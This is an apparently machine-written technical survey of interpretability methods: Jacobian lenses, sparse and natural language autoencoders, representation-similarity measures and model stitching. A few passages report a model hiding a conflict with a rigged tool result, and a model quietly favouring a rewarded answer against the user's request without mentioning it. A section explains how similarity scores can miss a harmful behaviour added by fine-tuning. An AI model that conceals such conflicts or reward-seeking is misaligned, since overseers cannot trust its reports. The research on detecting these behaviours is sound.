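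Another experiment suggests that readings alone don't show which outputs a representation influences. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. The researchers then swapped Spanish for French in the model's activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

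A failed swap is harder to interpret. Replacing one concept with another of the same kind, such as France with China, gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the strength of the swap was doubled. Failures were most common where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, which could mean that the model represents it in another form. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer that makes such tests easy to run. It shows the residual stream as a grid of tokens and layers, and a researcher can read any cell with two different lenses and then edit it.

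### How a sparse autoencoder builds its own dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't limited to concepts that have a word. It learns its dictionary from the activations themselves. For an activation h of D numbers, the encoder computes a strength for each of M features, where M is usually much larger than D, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

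The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are learned constants, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a large enough dictionary could copy every activation perfectly by using many features at once, and those features would not need to mean anything. The columns of W_dec also need a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate, without using fewer features.

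In the earlier example of three features sharing a plane, the cutoff σ removes the false readings when only one feature is active. When two are active, both readings are half their correct strength, so the decoder rebuilds the activation at half its correct length, with a squared error of 0.25. Training can adjust the encoder to reduce this error, but some interference between features usually remains.

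As a side effect, the penalty makes all strengths too small. Many newer SAEs therefore train on reconstruction error alone and use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

Training an SAE from scratch is expensive, so most researchers start with one that somebody else has published. Neuronpedia lists collections for several recent model families:

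| Collection | Publisher | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 |
| Gemma 4 SAEs | David Chanin | Gemma 4 |
| Qwen Scope | Alibaba | Qwen |
| Qwen 3.5 SAEs | David Chanin | Qwen 3.5 |
| Olmo 3 SAEs | David Chanin; Bartosz Cywinski | Olmo 3 7B; Olmo 3 32B |
| gpt-oss BatchTopK SAEs | Andy Arditi | gpt-oss |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B |

The largest open-weight models have less coverage. For instance, Neuronpedia hosts DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lists no SAE collection named after it.

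### From a feature to a label

The raw output of an SAE is something like "feature 31,204 at strength 8.2", where 31,204 is only an identifier. To find out what the feature responds to, a program runs a large amount of text through the model and collects the passages where the feature was strongest. It then gives those passages to a language model, which writes a short label for the feature.

A feature's page on Neuronpedia shows its label alongside the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens that its direction makes more likely. The page also gives the feature's density, meaning how often it is active, and has a box where visitors can test the feature on their own text. The density and the test box are useful because the label describes only the strongest examples, and a feature may respond to quite different text at lower strengths. The site covers more than 50 million features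 and other vectors, which visitors can search by label or by entering a sentence to see which ones respond.

Labels can easily be too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on patent claims and the language model labels it "legal text". A common check is whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in a random sample of text. Hardly any of that sample will be legal text, so the label "legal text" does almost as well as "patent claims" would. The error shows up only if someone also tests the label on contracts and court rulings.

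SAE features can also be broad. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations of activations with SAE features. They found strong agreement but had trouble measuring it precisely, because the explanations often included claims too specific to check against the features.

### Why two training runs give two dictionaries

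A hypothetical model represents only coloured shapes, with separate directions at right angles for red, blue, square and circle. Each input activates one colour and one shape, both at strength 1. An SAE with four features could learn those four directions. It could instead learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with each input using a single feature at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Under a TopK rule with k = 2, they score equally, and which one the SAE learns depends on its random starting values. The penalty on total strength favours the second dictionary, because its total is 1.41 per input and the first's is 2, even though the second has no feature for red.

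Dictionaries trained on real model activations also vary between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same Llama 3 8B activations and changed only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared between runs.

The absence of a feature from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the concept may be split across several features, or another run might have found it. A feature that is present can still be informative, because researchers can test its direction even if a second dictionary doesn't contain it.

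### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text in place of the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. One becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces that token's embedding with the activation, and the verbalizer then writes an explanation. The second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, becomes the reconstructor, which predicts the original activation from the explanation alone.

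Untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They take activations from the ends of text snippets, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be tracking at that point, and train both copies on the pairs of activations and summaries.

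Reinforcement learning follows. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes an explanation and receives the reward

r = −|h − AR(z)|²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial writing style. Without the supervised start, some early runs turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

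The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The supervised stage reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs in the paper ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and ran five evaluations on each. In each evaluation, a grader reads the explanation and tries to recover something already known about the text or the model's behavior. Scores rose during training for all three models. The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of the five evaluations, even though it had the poorest reconstructions. Some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA's score on classifying the text rose from 83% to 86%, so the supervised stage had already supplied most of what this test measures. The researchers also note that a language model with access to the original text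 would do well on all five. The tests are good for comparing NLAs, but they do not show that an NLA finds anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for that kind of hidden information by asking Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's historical period, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently held information that it could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the same test would show less on a stronger model.

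### Explanations that invent details

NLA explanations regularly contain false statements about the text. Given a passage on Korean history, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a historical source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, so they recommend reading the explanations for themes. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. These findings are of limited help because researchers usually cannot check claims about what the model is "thinking" the way they can check claims about the text.

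*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. An AI judge split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The last column shows how often a second judge, given only the explanation, picked the real continuation of the text from ten candidates.

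| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The first figure needs some care because a reasonable guess about what comes next would probably count as unsupported, since it is not in the text yet. Many of the claims, though, were plainly wrong. For example, one source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation included "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", among other names.

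Explanations can be this unreliable and still identify the right text so often because the reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can get back to the activation. "Ellzell" is false, but it shares an ending with "Grizzell" and may well help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what that activation does. A closely related method, developed independently by Chalnev, provides some evidence for this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

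A true and informative statement can also add nothing to the reward. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without an explanation, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has a squared error of 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, for an average of 2. If the explanation correctly states that the activation is horizontal, the same guess has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for ruling out half of the possibilities.

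Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the statement that the original was horizontal identifies it as "right", so the statement now earns a reward. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims. It can still reward false wording that helps the reconstructor, because it doesn't check the explanation against the text.

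Researchers disagree about whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased along with reconstruction quality. In both cases, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence of accuracy. The model card for the released Qwen verbalizer, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, lists a fraction of variance explained of 0.752, well within the range of the Claude NLAs. Yet 92.6% of this NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted.

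Bazzani and Mossing found that all of their evaluations improved over the first 100 training steps, but scores for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer then declined while the reconstructions kept improving. They also tried using an AI judge to reward true claims directly. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. When they used the reward only for a final 50 steps, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the explanations became somewhat less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added by steering.

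### One prompt, three kinds of reading

The lens readings in this table are real outputs from Gemma-3-4B. The SAE and NLA readings are invented to show the output format.

| Reader | Reading of "the animal that spins webs has" | Preparation for a new model | Steering check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "spiders" first at layers 22–24, then "legs", "claws" | Average derivatives over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens | Exchange the "spider" and "ant" amounts |
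| SAE | "arachnids" at 8.2, "animal body parts" at 3.1 | Train a dictionary for each layer, then label it | Add or remove a feature's direction |
| NLA | "A fact about spiders, with a number of legs likely to follow…" | Train two language models, first on summaries, then by reinforcement learning | Change "spider" to "ant" in the text and reconstruct both versions |

The lens takes by far the fewest resources to prepare. The standard recipe uses 128,000 tokens, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on only 10 texts still beat the other lenses. Most of the computation goes into derivatives, since each text needs one backward pass for every coordinate of the residual stream. A lens may need refitting for a different version of a model. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used 100 texts to fit a new lens to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma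 because Neuronpedia's ready-made lens came from the base model.

An SAE needs far more data. Goodfire used 3 billion tokens for one layer of Kimi K2. For a model of width 4,096, an SAE with 65,536 features has about 537 million parameters in its encoder and decoder, as many as the Jacobian matrices for all 32 layers of a model that wide. Once trained, though, an SAE takes little enough compute to run on every token.

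NLAs take a lot of compute to train and to use. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts and read selected passages instead.

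Researchers can also check one reader against another. For example, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's plain-English explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. SAE features supported this explanation with evidence that did not depend on the verbalizer's wording. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and the researchers also analyzed how the features influenced the answer.

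Steering can check all three, but it doesn't always test the whole reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in odd sentences. This supports the claim about the planned rhyme, but not the other claims in the explanation, several of which were made up. The edit may also have simply made "mouse" more likely in general.

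A second experiment avoids that objection. Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered with the difference between the two versions, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not ask for odd numbers, so the effect probably went through the model's representation of the reward. Steering with a random direction had less effect, so disturbing the activations probably doesn't explain the change by itself. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

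## How can the similarity of two models' representations be measured?

Lenses, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders all describe one model at a time. A researcher who only wants to know how similar two models' representations are can instead compute a single number from their activations.

To compare two models, researchers run the same N inputs through both, pick one layer in each, and save one activation vector per input. This gives two matrices, X with N rows and D columns, and Y with N rows and D′ columns. Every measure below relies on the fact that each row of X comes from the same input as the corresponding row of Y. The columns have no such correspondence. For text, researchers often average the activations over all tokens, so that each text gives one row even if the two models' tokenizers split it differently. They can also compare a language model with an image model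 by giving one a caption and the other the matching picture.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 30 measures and the changes of coordinates that leave each score the same. Three small models show why these changes matter. Model A has the activations (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, −1) for truck. Model B is A after the quarter turn described earlier. Model C is A with the first coordinate tripled, which gives (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, −1).

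### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that rise and fall together across the inputs as closely as possible:

ρ₁ = the highest correlation between Xa and Yb, over all weights a and b

It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and a common score is the average of all the correlations. The weights (1, 0) for A and (⅓, 0) for C both give 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −1 for truck, so their correlation is 1. Every other weighted sum in A also has an exact match in C, so the score is 1, as it is for A and B. Reversible shifts, rotations, stretches and skews don't change the score.

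CCA overstates similarity when there are few inputs. For example, if three inputs form a triangle in each model's two-dimensional representation, the models score 1 whatever the triangles' shapes. Researchers comparing layers of width 4,096 therefore need far more than 4,096 inputs to get a meaningful score.

SVCCA (singular vector CCA) reduces each matrix to the directions with the most variance and then applies CCA. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, Raghu (2017) compared two image networks trained on the same task. The most active neurons in one had no clear counterpart in the other, but SVCCA found combinations of neurons whose responses were nearly identical. Raghu also compared one network with itself at different points in training and found that the layers nearest the input settled first.

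Klabunde and colleagues' table lists SVCCA as sensitive to stretching and skewing, but Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* that neither affects it. The example supports the table, because the score falls from 1 to 0.89 if SVCCA keeps only the largest direction in A and in C. The score falls because the stretch has changed which direction is largest.

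### Dot products, distances and neighbours

Other measures avoid matching columns at all. They first compare the inputs with each other inside each model, and then check whether the two models give the same pattern. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this with dot products. After subtracting each column's average, which is already zero here, it computes the dot product of every pair of rows:

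| Model | cat·cat | dog·dog | truck·truck | cat·dog | cat·truck | dog·truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | −9 | −1 |

With K and L for the two models' tables of dot products, the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all nine combinations, so each pair of different inputs counts twice. A and B have identical tables and score 1. A and C score 50 / √(10 × 346) ≈ 0.85.

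Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two lists of distances. The Euclidean distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck are 1.41, 2.24 and 2.24 in A, and 3.16, 6.08 and 3.61 in C. The ordinary correlation between these lists is 0.62, but many researchers correlate the ranks instead, which gives 0.87. Results can also depend on the distance measure. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change the correlation between two activation vectors, which the original RSA used. Two RSA scores are therefore comparable only if both studies made the same choices.

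Mutual nearest neighbours uses even less of the geometry. For each input i, the software lists the k closest other inputs in each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

score = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 1, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbour in both A and C. The truck is equally far from the cat and the dog in A but closer to the dog in C, so the score is 1 if the software breaks the tie in favour of the dog and 0.67 if it breaks it in favour of the cat.

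| Measure | Rotation, shift or uniform scaling | Unequal stretching | Score for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | No change | No change | 1 |
| SVCCA | No change | Can change the score | 1, or 0.89 with one direction each |
| Linear CKA | No change | Can change the score | 0.85 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | No change | Can change the score | 0.62, or 0.87 with ranks |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, Euclidean distances | No change | Can change the score | 1 or 0.67 |

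Which number best describes the similarity of A and C depends on the question. A score of 1 is sensible for asking what information a later layer could extract, because a single linear layer can undo the stretch. But the stretch matters if the question is which inputs the model treats as similar, since it leaves the truck much closer to the dog than to the cat. Training is also sensitive to stretching, which Klabunde and colleagues report as one argument for CKA over CCA. An engineer who wants to copy a probe from A to B without converting it needs a stricter comparison than any in the table, because all of them ignore rotation.

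### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses these measures to argue that neural networks are becoming more alike. It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes, including image and language models, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. If the hypothesis is right, translating one model's activations into another's should become easier as models improve.

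"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured similarity mainly by mutual nearest neighbours. It compared 78 image models on photographs of places and found that the models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks were the most similar to each other. It also compared language models with image models on Wikipedia pictures and captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the pictures. Language models that agreed more with the image model DINOv2 also tended to score higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

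Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. Consider a model that learns which observations occur together. Under their assumptions, its ideal representation f satisfies

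f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Two scenes that occur together twice as often as chance would predict get a dot product of log 2 ≈ 0.69 plus the constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, the pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so an image model and a language model end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

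Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions don't correspond one-to-one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, and a photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions raised the agreement between language models and image models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

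### How much similarity arises by chance?

A score of 0.16 means an average of 1.6 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours matched. With 1,024 inputs, randomly paired pictures and captions would score about 0.01, so the agreement is weak but well above chance.

CKA has a much higher chance level. In the toy example, the scores for A and C can be recomputed after shuffling C's rows, so that A's cat might be paired with C's truck. The six possible orders give 0.85, 0.80 and 0.39, twice each, for an average of 0.68. A score of 0.85 on three inputs is therefore hardly evidence of anything. Shi and colleagues give the general formula for the average CKA after shuffling:

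√(P_A × P_B) / (N − 1)

P is the effective number of dimensions, roughly how many directions share the variance. With 1,024 inputs, the CKA between two models that each have 100 effective dimensions is about 0.10 by chance. If each has 400, it is about 0.39. Larger models tend to be wider, so the CKA between them can be higher even if their representations are no more alike.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify this problem and a second one caused by model depth. Since nobody knows which layers correspond, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model produces 768 scores, any of which could be high by chance, and deeper models produce more.

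One correction repeats the whole procedure on shuffled data. It shuffles the order of one model's inputs, using the same order at every layer, finds the highest score over all layer pairs, and repeats this many times. The score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If that score is 0.40 and the unshuffled data give 0.50, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17.

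Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45, and after the correction they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

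Shi and colleagues object that the correction may remove a real trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold. Suppose the best match between two models scores 0.6 at layers where chance would give 0.2, but chance gives 0.5 at other layers. Correcting the maximum leaves 0.2, while correcting at the matching layers would leave 0.5. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the maximum turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the corrected trend kept its original direction. The raw CKA trend and its disappearance after correction are therefore both poor evidence about whether models converge. Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at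 every layer.

### What happens with more inputs?

The trend in neighbours can also depend on the size of the set. In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two models agree because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of neighbours, k, at 10 and enlarged the set. The score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger set, the car's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the image model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

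Pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same test, so representations can be similar even when measured on large sets. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the set's size, the score for the language-image pair stayed stable as the set grew. Language and image models apparently have similar broad categories in their representations but differ in the finer details.

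Captions that leave out details could explain this, so Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer ones for a standard set of labeled photographs. Agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two image models. They also repeated the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that outperformed the strongest in the 2024 study on reasoning tests did not agree more with DINOv2, contrary to the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense.

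You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, asked whether models that share neighbours also agree on how far away those neighbours are. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log(distance in X / distance in Y)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. For a 10% mismatch, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these settings, the models kept 86%, 39% and 6% of their original score. Some drop was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter.

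You and colleagues also looked for agreement beyond close neighbours. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links the two networks shared. This overlap also grew with model size, which they took as evidence of global convergence. But such a network always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the result adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

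Language and image models still agree on coarse neighbourhoods more than chance would predict, and this agreement grew with model size in the model families tested. Little evidence supports the claim that they are approaching one identical representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* on philosophical grounds, arguing that similar internal structure could reflect a spurious correlation, and that showing two models represent the same reality would require a stronger criterion for what their activations are about.

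Results within one kind of data are more relevant to someone comparing two language models than results across different kinds, and they show much greater similarity. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from several families descriptions of images in the same category. The models' RSA scores were between 0.94 and 0.98, even though the test depended on fine distinctions.

### Testing the measures on known answers

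Nobody knows the correct similarity score for real models, so Gröger and colleagues also tested the correction on artificial data. They generated pairs of matrices from independent random numbers, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, so that any similarity was accidental. Uncorrected scores rose with the number of dimensions, while corrected scores stayed at zero. The corrected scores falsely indicated similarity in at most about 5% of cases, which was the intended limit. When the researchers added a shared signal to both matrices, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger.

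The depth correction was tested the same way, on artificial models with 2 to 128 unrelated layers. Without correction, the highest score across pairs of layers grew with depth. It still grew when each pair's score was corrected before taking the maximum, so software has to apply the correction to the final score it reports.

Shi and colleagues study a case where two models are known to be equivalent. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one matrix, E, and reconstructs it with another, W. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, changes the representation but leaves every output the same. Shi and colleagues prove that two such models, trained to the optimum on the same data from different random starting values, almost always have a CKA below 1. In their idealised form of training, more data does not fix this, but a small penalty on large parameters does,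 because it leaves only one solution up to rotation. Experiments confirmed the main predictions for linear autoencoders, but some results from ordinary networks contradicted them. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about CKA, but it can't be used to predict how far two real models will differ.

Neither group checked whether removing one concept from a model lowers the score, the test that would matter most to a safety reviewer.

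### Toolboxes, datasets and maps

The formulas take only a few lines of code, so the software mainly helps with collecting activations and estimating uncertainty. rsatoolbox, an open-source Python package from neuroscience, covers RSA from raw measurements to final statistics. It can recompute a score on many random resamples of the inputs to give a range instead of a single number. THINGSvision, another Python package, extracts activations from many image models through one interface and includes CKA and RSA. Gröger and colleagues have published the code for their correction.

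Researchers can also use saved activations to compare models without running them. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) provides activations from 1,697 image models on eight standard image collections. Each row contains an image's ID, its label, the model's name and the activation, so researchers can match the same image across models. A separate registry lists each model's architecture, size and training data. The models form more than 1.4 million pairs, enough to study how similarity depends on width or training data.

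SEMASIA has only one activation per image and model, from the last layer before the output. Users therefore don't have to search for the best pair of layers to compare, but they can't use the dataset to study earlier layers. It doesn't include language models, and Pandolfo and colleagues left out the largest image models because of hardware limits.

Visual tools show details that a similarity score leaves out. Algorithms such as t-SNE and UMAP arrange high-dimensional activations on a flat map and are designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Pandolfo and colleagues mapped one model's 2,048-dimensional activations this way, and images of flowers from two collections appeared in the same area. UMAP Tour, an interactive viewer, aligns the maps of two image networks so that a user can find the same images in both. Such maps help users spot a group of images that one model keeps together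 and another splits up. But two dimensions can't preserve all the distances among thousands of points, so a gap on the map needs checking against the original activations.

### What a high score can hide

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and compares the old and new versions on 10,000 inputs to check whether anything important has changed. She uses mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. The new version has learned a harmful behavior that affects only 10 of the inputs, and their activations have moved so far that all their neighbours are different. This changes 100 entries on their own neighbour lists and about 100 on other inputs' lists, or about 200 of 100,000 entries in total, so the score is about 0.998. If none of her inputs triggers the behavior, the score is 1.

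CKA can miss the same change for another reason, which is that it weights each direction by the square of its variance. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of language and image models, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight. If the harmful behavior adds a new direction that is uncorrelated with the old ones and has a tenth of the variance of the largest, CKA stays above 0.995. SVCCA might discard the new direction before making the comparison.

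A low CKA score isn't a reliable sign that two models behave differently either, since models can compute the same outputs from dissimilar representations, as the linear autoencoders show. Klabunde and colleagues recommend also measuring the similarity of outputs, because each kind of measure gives only a partial view. But comparing outputs won't reveal a rare behavior that the test inputs never trigger.

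With mutual nearest neighbours, the software computes an overlap for every input before averaging, so the developer can at least sort her 10,000 inputs by overlap and read those with the lowest. The 10 changed inputs would be among them, with an overlap of zero, but she would still have to work out what they have in common.

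## Can a concept found in one model be located in another?

A similarity score does not show where a concept found in one model is located in another. Finding and labeling concepts takes a lot of work. Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for Kimi K2 required activations for 3 billion tokens, and the next model would need its own autoencoder. If researchers could locate the same concepts in another model, they could reuse their labels, probes and steering directions, and would only have to do most of this work once.

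### Stitching two models together

Stitching fits a map from model A's activations to model B's. It starts from the same two matrices as a similarity score, X for model A and Y for model B. After subtracting each column's average, a researcher looks for the matrix M that makes XM as close as possible to Y. The least-squares solution, which minimises the total squared error |XM − Y|², is

M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

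In the earlier example of cat, dog and truck, where model B was model A after a quarter turn, the formula gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix turns (x, y) into (−y, x), which is the quarter turn. It maps the step from cat to dog in A, (−1, 1), to (−1, −1), which is the step from cat to dog in B.

Two common variants restrict M. Ridge regression penalizes large entries by replacing XᵀX with XᵀX + λI. Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, so it cannot stretch anything. These restrictions help because M has so many entries. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports maps with up to 4.2 million entries, each fitted on 128 inputs. A map like that can fit its training inputs perfectly and still fail on new inputs, so the results on new inputs matter most. In 70 to 97% of those cases,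 the mapped activation was closer to the correct activation than to any of 31 others, compared with 3% by chance.

Steering directions and probes have to be transferred between models differently. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, multiply a steering direction by M because it is a step from one activation to another. A probe scores activations, so they use a map in the opposite direction to take B's activation back to A, where the probe can score it. In model C from the earlier example, which is A with the first coordinate tripled, the steering direction (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (⅓, 1). The transferred probe gives cat, dog and truck the same scores as in A (1, 1 and −2). Using (3, 1) as the probe would give 9, 1 and −10. With a pure rotation, both rules give the same vector.

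In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between small and large models of the same family, then started a computation in one model and finished it in the other. GPT-2 small has a next-token loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium has 2.77, where lower is better. Starting in small and finishing in medium gave 3.08. The larger model could evidently use the smaller one's activations, but it did no better than the smaller model alone. Gemma-2-2B and 9B did worse, with a loss of 3.28 compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone.

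The same maps can move a whole sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the small model to the large one. Software maps the large model's activation down to the small model, applies the small model's SAE, and maps the result back up. The maps are linear apart from a constant offset, so they can be merged into the SAE's own parameters to produce a new SAE for the large model. But the new SAE can only read and write in as many dimensions as the small model has, which for the Gemma pair is 2,304 of the large model's 3,584. Chen and colleagues found the transferred SAEs clearly worse than ones trained on the large model, though still useful as a starting point. In a pair of Pythia models, further training of a transferred SAE reached a given quality with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

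### Describing inputs by their distance from anchors

Relative representations, the method of Moschella and colleagues, need no map. They describe each input x by its similarity s to k fixed anchor inputs:

r(x) = (s(x, a₁), s(x, a₂), …, s(x, a_k))

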